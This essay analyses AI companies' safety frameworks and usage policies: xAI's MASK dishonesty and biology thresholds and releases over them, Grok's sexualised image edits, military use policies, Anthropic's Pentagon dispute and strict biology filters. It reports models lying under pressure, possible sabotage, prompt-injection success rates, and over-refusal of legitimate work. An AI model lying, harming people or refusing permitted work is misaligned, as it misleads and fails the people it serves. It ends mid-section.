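OpenAI and Anthropic word most of their thresholds in general terms, so people can disagree about whether a model has crossed one. From August 2025 to June 2026, the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now trading as SpaceXAI), set two numerical limits. The company published scores that anyone could compare with one of them, so its record is a good test of how much a policy's text reveals.

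### The two limits

xAI started with blanks. In a draft framework from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave its threshold for a test of practical virology as "X%", with 15% as an example. Expert virologists average 22.1% on that test. The company promised an update within three months but took six. In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, though an adviser said the company had run tests.

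The finished Risk Management Framework appeared on 20 August. In it, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model:

- It must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.
- It must lie on fewer than 1 in 2 questions in MASK, a test of honesty.

The later version of xAI's policy no longer included the draft's virology threshold. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), published the same day as that version, gave the model's virology score as 60%. The score doesn't prove that xAI dropped the threshold to keep Grok 4 from failing it. xAI removes safeguards for such tests, and it may have meant the threshold to apply to a model with safeguards on.

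MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers first put the model in a situation where lying is useful. For example, they might tell it to write publicity for a slimming tea and then have a customer ask whether the tea burns fat. Next, they ask about the same fact in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them.

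The score is the share of *all* questions on which this happens, so a model with inconsistent beliefs has fewer chances to lie. Suppose a model has consistent beliefs on only 600 of 1,000 questions and contradicts them on 430. It scores 43% and passes, although it lied on 72% of the questions where it could have.

A 50% limit sounds absurd for a company that advertises its models as "maximally truth-seeking", as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, though a little less so because MASK pushes models to lie and ordinary users mostly don't. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, raises a more serious objection, that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model might refuse to lie about slimming tea but still sabotage its developer, or play a dishonest publicist on request but be harmless. The writer later noted that xAI had not replied.

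### The scores

| Model and date of report | Dishonesty on MASK | Result against the 50% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 43% | Under |
| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | 71.9% | Over |
| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Under with reasoning, over without |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Just under |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 | 27% on a modified version | Under |
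| Grok 4.5, July 2026 | 0.67% with new grading | No limit any more |
| Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 1.90% with new grading | No limit any more |

xAI first breached the limit six days after setting it. Its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reports the score of 71.9% without mentioning the limit. The card says the result raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming and xAI did not expect it to be widely used as a general assistant. This is a sensible argument for exempting coding models, but the limit had no such exemption. The card also acknowledges that customers could use the model for general chat.

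xAI's conduct with Grok 4 Fast is harder to excuse. The framework stated that xAI instructs its models not to deceive users. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that an instruction of this kind cut the model's dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning and from 63% to 54% without. The card says in one passage that xAI adopted the measure and in another that the deployed prompt contained no such instruction. xAI advised customers who needed a truthful model to add one themselves. It could have added the sentence to its own prompt with almost no effort, though the version without reasoning would still have exceeded the limit.

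Grok 4.1's scores came very close to the limit, and again xAI did not mention this. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) credits honesty training with reducing the model's lies, though both versions lied more often than Grok 4. A score of 49% on 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could easily have been above 50%. A cautious company would have required a score of about 47% or less, or run more tests.

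The biology limit was ambiguous in a different way, because xAI never specified whether it applied to ordinary questions or to ones with added text designed to trick the input filter. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3% of ordinary restricted biology questions, which is under the 5% limit, but it missed 20% when testers added such text, which is four times the limit. The model might also have refused some questions that the filter let through, so the higher figure is not clearly a breach.

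xAI changed the test in April 2026. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a "modified version" of MASK but does not describe the changes. It lists Grok 4 at 43%, the same figure as before, so readers can't tell whether xAI retested the older model or compared results from two different tests. xAI also released Grok 4.20's multi-agent mode without a MASK score because the test interfered with the agents' instructions.

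Some of the worst results were on tests for which xAI's framework set no limit. Attackers who hid malicious instructions in an agent's material succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. The framework did not require any specific response to a rise of that size.

### Why precision is not strictness

How much a threshold restrains a developer depends on how likely a model is to fail it and how likely that failure is to stop the release. If 40% of a company's models exceed a numerical limit but the company releases them anyway, the limit prevents no releases. Another company might promise only to withhold models whose risks it finds unacceptable. If it finds the risks of 10% of its models unacceptable and withholds half of those, its vaguer promise prevents the release of 5% of its models.

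xAI's framework left the second chance very low from the start. It called the limits "risk acceptance criteria", but it also allowed the company to release a model if the expected benefits outweighed the risk that a benchmark had identified. It did not say who would decide this or whether the public would hear about it. Another clause let xAI answer dangerous requests from vetted users, including "large enterprise customers under contract", if it knew their purposes were benign.

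The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, reached a similar conclusion. It found that "no procedure connects threshold breaches to deployment decisions", which made xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding. Five of the companies returned the Index's survey, but xAI did not. The Index also urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. xAI's record suggests that this would achieve little unless Anthropic also said what would happen when a model breached one.

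The Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so it assessed an earlier version of xAI's framework than the current one. In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed the framework and adapted it to California's SB 53, keeping both limits and the clause about benefits. From January 2026, the company was legally required to follow that version. It reported no MASK score above 50% while the legal requirement and the limit were both in force. This may be because of the law, or because Grok had improved or the test had changed.

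In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) removed MASK and both numerical limits. The company now promises to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin of safety. It also dropped the clause about benefits and the exception for large enterprise customers, though it may still give trusted partners fuller access. On paper, the new framework addresses the Index's complaint, because release now depends on the assessment. If the company's leaders took this requirement seriously, it could stop a model that the old limit would have allowed.

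However, outsiders can no longer check whether the company's models stay below its safety thresholds. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model scores below the framework's thresholds for dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the framework it cites contains no figures. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the expert average, and nobody outside the company can say what score would have been too high.

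Numerical thresholds are therefore useful even when the developer doesn't follow them. xAI deserves some credit for publishing both its limit and its models' scores, because that is how we know it released models over the limit. If it had made only a vague promise, the same releases would not have visibly broken any rule.

The company had a fair reason to change its honesty test. The new grading does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, which removes many of MASK's less worrying cases. But the fall from 27% to 0.67% combines the effect of the new grading with any real improvement. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes the result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result", which is how xAI had always treated it.

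### The missing threshold for AI research

xAI has never had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all do. On this subject, its 2025 frameworks said only that xAI might publish figures such as the share of its code that models write. The current version lists four main risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and does not include faster AI research among them.

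xAI cannot easily plead that the ability is hard to measure, because it measures it and advertises the results. The Grok 4.6 card has a section on the model's ability to automate the training and testing of new versions of itself. On an internal set of the company's own engineering tasks, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1%, compared with 40.6% for Grok 4.3. In another trial, an early version spent five hours trying to speed up its own responses. It worked through 297 ideas and proposed seven changes to the code, three of which the company now uses in its public chat service.

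These gains were small, at 1.5% and 3.1% for two stages of producing a response, and are no sign of runaway self-improvement. But SpaceXAI expects such progress to reinforce the "model-training loop" and lead to more capable models, and Anthropic and OpenAI describe much the same process as a danger. The lack of a threshold for it is the most informative omission in xAI's text, since the company already has the tests and would only need to choose a score at which to pause and reconsider.

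### The Grok image case

Neither of xAI's numerical limits covered the harm that caused it the most trouble. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, the social network that hosts Grok, asked the chatbot to edit photographs of real women to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok posted the edited pictures, some of which showed children, in public replies.

xAI's acceptable use policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. A picture of someone in a bikini may not be pornographic, so the policy arguably left a gap for some of the images of adults, but not for sexualised images of children. The company's technical rules were narrower. Its model cards from 2025 list child sexual abuse material among the things its models must refuse, but not sexualised pictures of adults without their consent. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI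 gave a ban on adult content as an example of a restriction that customers could add for themselves.

On 9 January X made the image tools in Grok's replies available only to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify, but X was still selling access to the feature. On 14 January, after the images had been international news for almost two weeks, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they are illegal.

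Governments moved at about the same speed. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's Attorney General announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. The European Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January under its law on online platforms. Opening an investigation does not establish guilt, so the outcomes deserve more weight.

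The timing also casts doubt on xAI's claim, in its framework dated 30 December, that Grok's presence on X was a safeguard against catastrophic risks because the company could watch public conversations and respond rapidly. These images appeared publicly on X, a network under the same ownership as xAI, and the problem was obvious. xAI still took about two weeks to impose a broad block, so its monitoring is unlikely to catch a subtle danger quickly. The June framework omits the claim about rapid response but still lists public comments on X as one way to spot incidents.

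### Text or enforcement

Enforcement is stronger evidence than the policy's text. A company can write a lenient limit for many reasons, including inexperience with a new test, and a company that puts safety first might have chosen a 50% limit as a starting point. The text alone, including its gap on AI research, might multiply by 1.5 the odds that xAI puts releases ahead of its own safety rules, raising a reader's estimate from 50% to 60%.

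Releasing models over the limit is harder to explain innocently. A company that put safety first might have decided that MASK was a poor test, but it would probably have said so and changed the rule before the release. If 60% of companies that put releases first would have ignored the limit this way, compared with 20% of those that put safety first, the odds that xAI put releases first triple. The image case adds less, because the same lax management could explain both and because it concerns everyday abuse rather than catastrophe. It multiplies the odds by another 1.5, so the evidence from enforcement alone gives odds of 4.5:1, or 82%.

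The framework's text still matters because it set the limit against which the scores could be compared. But someone who read only xAI's framework in August 2025 would have seen unusually exact rules and, within a week, would have had a mistaken view of their effect.

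## Military and government exceptions in usage policies

The limits that xAI exceeded applied to its own releases, while usage policies restrict customers. Armies and spy agencies are unusual customers because their lawful work includes killing people and secretly watching them. At the start of 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Google had published rules against much of that work. By February 2025 all three had loosened them, and Anthropic had written exceptions to its rules for selected government agencies. A year later Anthropic refused to drop its last two restrictions for the Pentagon, and the US government tried to cut the company off from federal business.

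### How the bans changed

| Developer and date | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | No using the service to "develop or use weapons"; no general ban on military use |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | The general usage policy, with no published exceptions for governments | Selected agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
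| Meta, November 2024 | No use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" | The same ban, with an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons meant "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people"; no surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No list of banned applications; a promise of oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

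OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" during a general rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI then gave a second reason, that some national security work fits its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was already developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason is more believable because the old ban was easy to apply, whereas a reader of the new rule cannot tell whether planning fuel deliveries for a bombing raid counts as using a weapon. OpenAI later made larger deals, agreeing in December 2024 to work with the defence company Anduril on protection against drones and winning a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025.

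Anthropic kept its general rules and wrote exceptions for particular agencies. In June 2024 it said that its bans on weapons, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations would still apply to those agencies. That November it joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies.

Meta announced its exception three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version of Llama, Meta's family of models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, argued that America and its allies would benefit if American open models became the world's standard. Meta gives Llama away, so it stood to earn little directly, but it had good reason to show Washington that its models helped America too. Its ban on military use had not stopped the Chinese researchers, because anyone who downloads a model can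 ignore its usage rules.

Google made the pledges in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. When it dropped them, it cited global competition and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The pledges were still in force in 2022, when Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon AI contract worth up to $200 million, and that December the Pentagon launched its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini.

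Four companies relaxed their restrictions on military or government use within 13 months, so the changes reveal little about how their priorities differ. A developer that put revenue first would have welcomed the changes, but so would one whose leaders had concluded from the war in Ukraine and China's progress in AI that democratic armies needed the technology. How the companies made the changes is slightly more informative. Meta and Anthropic announced exceptions for specific kinds of customer, while OpenAI removed a ban without drawing attention to it.

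### What the Pentagon could already do with Claude

The fullest public account of Anthropic's exceptions comes from later litigation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms since March 2025.

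By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military and government work permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations. The exceptions had grown well beyond the analysis that Anthropic described in 2024. Throughout this period, the policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon did not treat these bans as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026 Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

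### The demand and the refusal

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two old bans.

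Anthropic's chief executive defended its exclusions of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for different reasons. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. A promise to obey the law would not prevent it, because the US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He said he had offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

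NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier having any say at all. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it gave the Pentagon its best argument, because no commander wants to wait for a company's permission during a battle.

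The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that backed the government in court, made the same argument in terms of accountability. It said a company may decline the government's business but should not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have avoided the veto by switching.

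On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government exclude suppliers whose products might be open to sabotage. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

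### The blacklisting

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He wrote that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose.

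Negotiations continued anyway. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reported that Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when the announcement came. The formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

The Treasury, the State Department, NASA and others cut off access within days. More than 100 business customers raised concerns with Anthropic, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100% of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

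The letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Amodei said the letter covered only the use of Claude as a "direct part of" military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single supplier of language models.

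The government also remained interested in Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and White House officials met Amodei to discuss collaboration. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. Lin found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public. She relied heavily on a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk had increased because it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model. The government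 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the management of an active war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation. The majority also noted that restrictions inside Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

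The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The rulings differ partly because the cases involved different statutes. The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case refers to "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company in a contract dispute. The judges also disagreed about motive, and both sides had some evidence. Michael's memo supports Lin, because an official who cared only about the contract term had no reason to mention the press. But Amodei had argued publicly for AI safety for years, and the government penalised his company only after it refused the term, which supports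 the opposing view.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The request still appears to be pending in early December 2026. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the ban across the rest of the government and the boycott by military contractors.

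### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the blacklisting. The published contract language lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept without its two exceptions. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

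The clause in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon requires human control of a weapon only where an existing rule already does. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. The clause adds no rule of OpenAI's own, but it gives OpenAI grounds to complain if the Pentagon breaks its rules.

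The original terms on surveillance had a similar weakness, and critics attacked them immediately. OpenAI's Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days the company announced an amendment stating that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also covers tracking people through commercially purchased data, which was Amodei's main example of legal surveillance.

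The amended clause is in one way stricter on paper than Anthropic's, since it does not contain the word "mass". But it begins by describing the limit as consistent with applicable laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids nothing those laws permit. The word "intentionally" could also exempt information about Americans that an agency collects while watching foreigners.

OpenAI said it would also protect its limits by running the models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety systems in place and involving employees with security clearances. If these measures work as described, OpenAI may see more of what the Pentagon does than Anthropic could. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was describing a direct competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight, but the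 contract's wording makes clear that the limits depend on existing law and policy.

### What "domestic", "mass" and "fully" leave permitted

Anthropic's two red lines are also narrower than they sound.

The word "domestic" leaves foreigners abroad unprotected. Amodei supports lawful foreign intelligence work, so an agency could use Claude to analyse the phone records of an entire foreign city without violating the restriction. The word is also imprecise. The court record describes a ban on mass surveillance "of Americans", while Amodei's statement refers to "mass domestic surveillance". The first wording covers an American living in Paris, but the second may not. A French student in Ohio may be protected only under the second.

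The word "mass" leaves room for surveillance of individuals, and neither description gives a number of people at which surveillance becomes "mass." If an agency used Claude to compile profiles of 200 Americans a day, each with a separate lawful justification, it would have profiles of 73,000 people after a year. The collection as a whole might be mass surveillance even though no single profile is.

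The word "fully" probably leaves the most uses permitted. Amodei defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. A system that finds targets, ranks them and recommends a weapon is only partially autonomous if a person approves each strike. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each approval could get through 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift. The definition does not specify how much time or information the officer must have, or whether a person who accepts nearly every recommendation is really making the decision.

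The ban on such weapons may also be temporary. Amodei objects largely because today's models are not reliable enough and proper oversight is lacking, so better models and safeguards would remove most of his objection. His objection to domestic surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a more capable model can extract more from the same records.

Despite these gaps, the red lines would forbid a system that watches the whole American population or a drone swarm that finds and attacks targets without supervision. Existing law does not clearly forbid either. But Anthropic does not keep Claude out of killing or spying, though the dispute might suggest it does.

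### Rules the developer cannot enforce

Anthropic could not have checked for itself whether the Pentagon obeyed the two bans. The limits on military work were "purely contractual", in the words of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

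The company therefore has to rely on what customers, contractors and journalists tell it, which works poorly. During a military operation, for example, an Anthropic executive made a comment to a software supplier that the Pentagon took as questioning Claude's use. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Michael's memo still cited the comment as a sign of hostility, and the D.C. Circuit treated the disagreement as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt whether Claude would perform when needed. Suppliers will stop asking how their products are used if doing so counts against them.

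Amodei has reportedly said that one strike in which the military was said to have used Claude did not violate the red lines, because a human made the final decision, and that he did not know how the system had been used. These remarks are consistent only because the ban is so narrow. If a human decision is enough to make a weapon partially autonomous, Amodei needs to know only that someone approved the strike, and he would have to learn even that from the military. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the armed forces say humans make the final calls. A ban on careless approval would require Anthropic to know what Claude recommended, how often it was wrong and how long the officer looked at the evidence.

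Before 2026, Anthropic benefited from having a ban it could not enforce. It collected the revenue and kept its reputation, and if a customer broke the rule, the blame would fall on the customer. These benefits do not explain Anthropic's refusal to drop the ban well, because a company that valued it only for appearances would have given it up when it became expensive.

An unenforceable term can still have some effect, because government lawyers read contracts and an official planning a surveillance programme might hesitate to use a tool whose terms forbid it. The Pentagon appears to have taken the terms seriously, since it would otherwise have had little reason to fight bans on things it said it had no plans to do.

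### The scope of Claude's constitution

Anthropic also shapes Claude's behaviour through training, which a customer cannot ignore as easily as a contract. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants the model to have. Critics point out that the constitution covers only "mainline, general-access Claude models". Anthropic says in the document that it has some models for specialised uses that do not fully fit the constitution.

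The constitution does not name the specialised models, but Claude Gov is an obvious candidate because Anthropic built it for national security users and does not offer it to the public. According to the court record, Claude Gov still has some of the commercial model's protections, which include training in human values. Outsiders cannot tell which of the constitution's principles the government's models follow.

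This uncertainty mattered in court. The D.C. Circuit listed constitutional training among the restrictions that might stop Claude from carrying out a task. In California, the government repeatedly cited an incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. If the Pentagon's version has looser training, the incident is weak evidence of how that version would behave in a war.

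The exemption has a sensible rationale, since an intelligence analyst may need help with material that a model for the general public should refuse to discuss. Anthropic also chose to disclose the exemption. But it could publish the principles that its government and public models share, and doing so would not reveal any secrets. Until it does, the constitution is not good evidence of how Claude behaves in government use, where a model without ethical limits could do the most damage.

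### Revenue, patriotism, fear and principle

Revenue explains the earlier changes reasonably well, because every company that loosened its rules, except perhaps Meta, could expect to sell more. But the first AI contracts were small for companies of this size. Anthropic's was worth at most $100 million a year, and the company later feared losses at least 20 times as large. Government customers may matter more for the influence and credibility they bring than for what they pay.

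The companies themselves prefer to cite patriotism as their reason. That is easy to claim, but Anthropic's exclusions do fit a patriotic motive. They protect Americans from their own government while allowing foreign intelligence work and most military uses. A company that objected to violence or spying in general would have set different limits. Anthropic also gave up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, which is consistent with the same motive.

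Fear of retaliation can't explain the changes of 2024 and early 2025, when nobody had threatened to blacklist an American developer, but it is a much better explanation of what companies have accepted since. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. OpenAI signed after seeing how Anthropic was treated. Altman said he wanted to calm the dispute and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, which is consistent with fear, opportunism, or an honest belief that a weak limit was better than none.

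Suppose that under such a threat, 95% of companies that prioritize government business would accept the Pentagon's terms, and so would 80% of companies that prioritize limits on surveillance and weapons. Acceptance would then multiply the odds that a company prioritizes government business by only about 1.2, so a reader who thought this 50% likely would now think it 54% likely. OpenAI's signature is therefore weaker evidence of its priorities than its critics assume. The drafting is a little stronger evidence, because the company first published terms with an obvious gap on surveillance and fixed them only after an outcry.

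A refusal is much more informative under the same guesses. Of the companies that put the limits first, 20% would refuse, compared with only 5% of the others, so a refusal quadruples the odds that a company puts the limits first. A reader who had thought this 50% likely would now think it 80% likely. Principle is the natural explanation in Anthropic's case, partly because its military terms had included the two bans from the start.

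A factor of two is more reasonable than four, because Anthropic may have underestimated how much refusing would harm it. Hegseth had stated his threat before Anthropic refused, but the company may have thought that he was bluffing or that a court would stop him, as one later did in part. It may also have expected a public stand to win over customers and staff. A factor of two gives a probability of 67%, which applies only to the two uses that Anthropic refused. During the same negotiations, it agreed to drop most of its other restrictions on military work, and no public threat had yet forced it to.

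## Restrictions that cost the developer revenue

Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business by refusing to drop two restrictions, but developers also restrict sales when nobody is threatening them. Restrictions that turn paying customers away can be good evidence of a developer's priorities if they actually reduce sales and the developer gets nothing of similar value in return. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited them in October 2026 as proof that the company makes sacrifices for safety.

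### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in China, but Chinese companies were still reaching Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic closed this gap in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in an unsupported region. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, that firm can no longer use Claude. According to The Decoder, the rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. Anthropic said it made the change because the Chinese government can legally compel such companies to share data and cooperate with its intelligence services, wherever they operate.

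TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible loss from the ban in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, and at that rate a loss of $300 million a year would be less than half a percent of sales. It would have been a much larger share in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller.

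The ban also has business benefits. It helps protect against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, and Anthropic gave this as a reason for the ban. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) describes distillation as a threat to the whole business of the leading American companies, because open models, most of them Chinese, imitate the models these companies have spent heavily to build. The ban may also have pleased the US government, which had awarded Anthropic a Pentagon contract two months earlier. Finally, Anthropic may have expected to lose some of the banned customers anyway. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company has warned investors that future American rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. If it expected such rules, the ban gave up only the revenue it would have earned from those customers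 before the rules took effect.

The breadth of the ban is evidence that preventing distillation was not the only motive. Just to stop rivals from copying Claude, Anthropic could have barred Chinese AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned carmakers and retailers. Winning government favour is harder to rule out as a motive, though five months later Anthropic was willing to give up a great deal of that favour.

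### Biology filters

Anthropic's filters block many legitimate questions about biology. Amodei said biologists joke about how strict they are and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). He justified the filters by citing worrying results from trials of how much models help with biological weapons, and said Anthropic had blocked possible attempts at such misuse.

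Strict filters produce many false alarms for each dangerous conversation they stop, because dangerous requests are so rare. Suppose that 20 out of a million conversations about biology are dangerous. A loose filter that catches 80% of those and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the rest stops 16 dangerous conversations and about 2,000 harmless ones. A strict filter that catches 95% and wrongly blocks 2% stops 19 dangerous conversations and about 20,000 harmless ones. The strict filter therefore blocks about 18,000 more harmless conversations to stop three more dangerous ones. If each wrongly blocked conversation loses the company $2 on average, the extra protection costs about $12,000 per additional dangerous conversation stopped.

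A strict filter can irritate users a lot while costing the developer little revenue. The larger loss may be to research, since Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases. Anthropic can also recover some of the lost revenue by letting biomedical organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as the heavily filtered Fable 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

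The obvious business motive is legal and reputational protection, because a biological attack planned with Claude could ruin Anthropic. But its rivals face the same danger, so this motive explains why Anthropic's filters would be stricter than theirs only if a company known for caution has more to lose. False alarms aren't to a company's credit in themselves, since a crude filter is cheaper to build than an accurate one, and a company that cared about both safety and medicine would pay for accuracy.

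### The delayed release of Mythos

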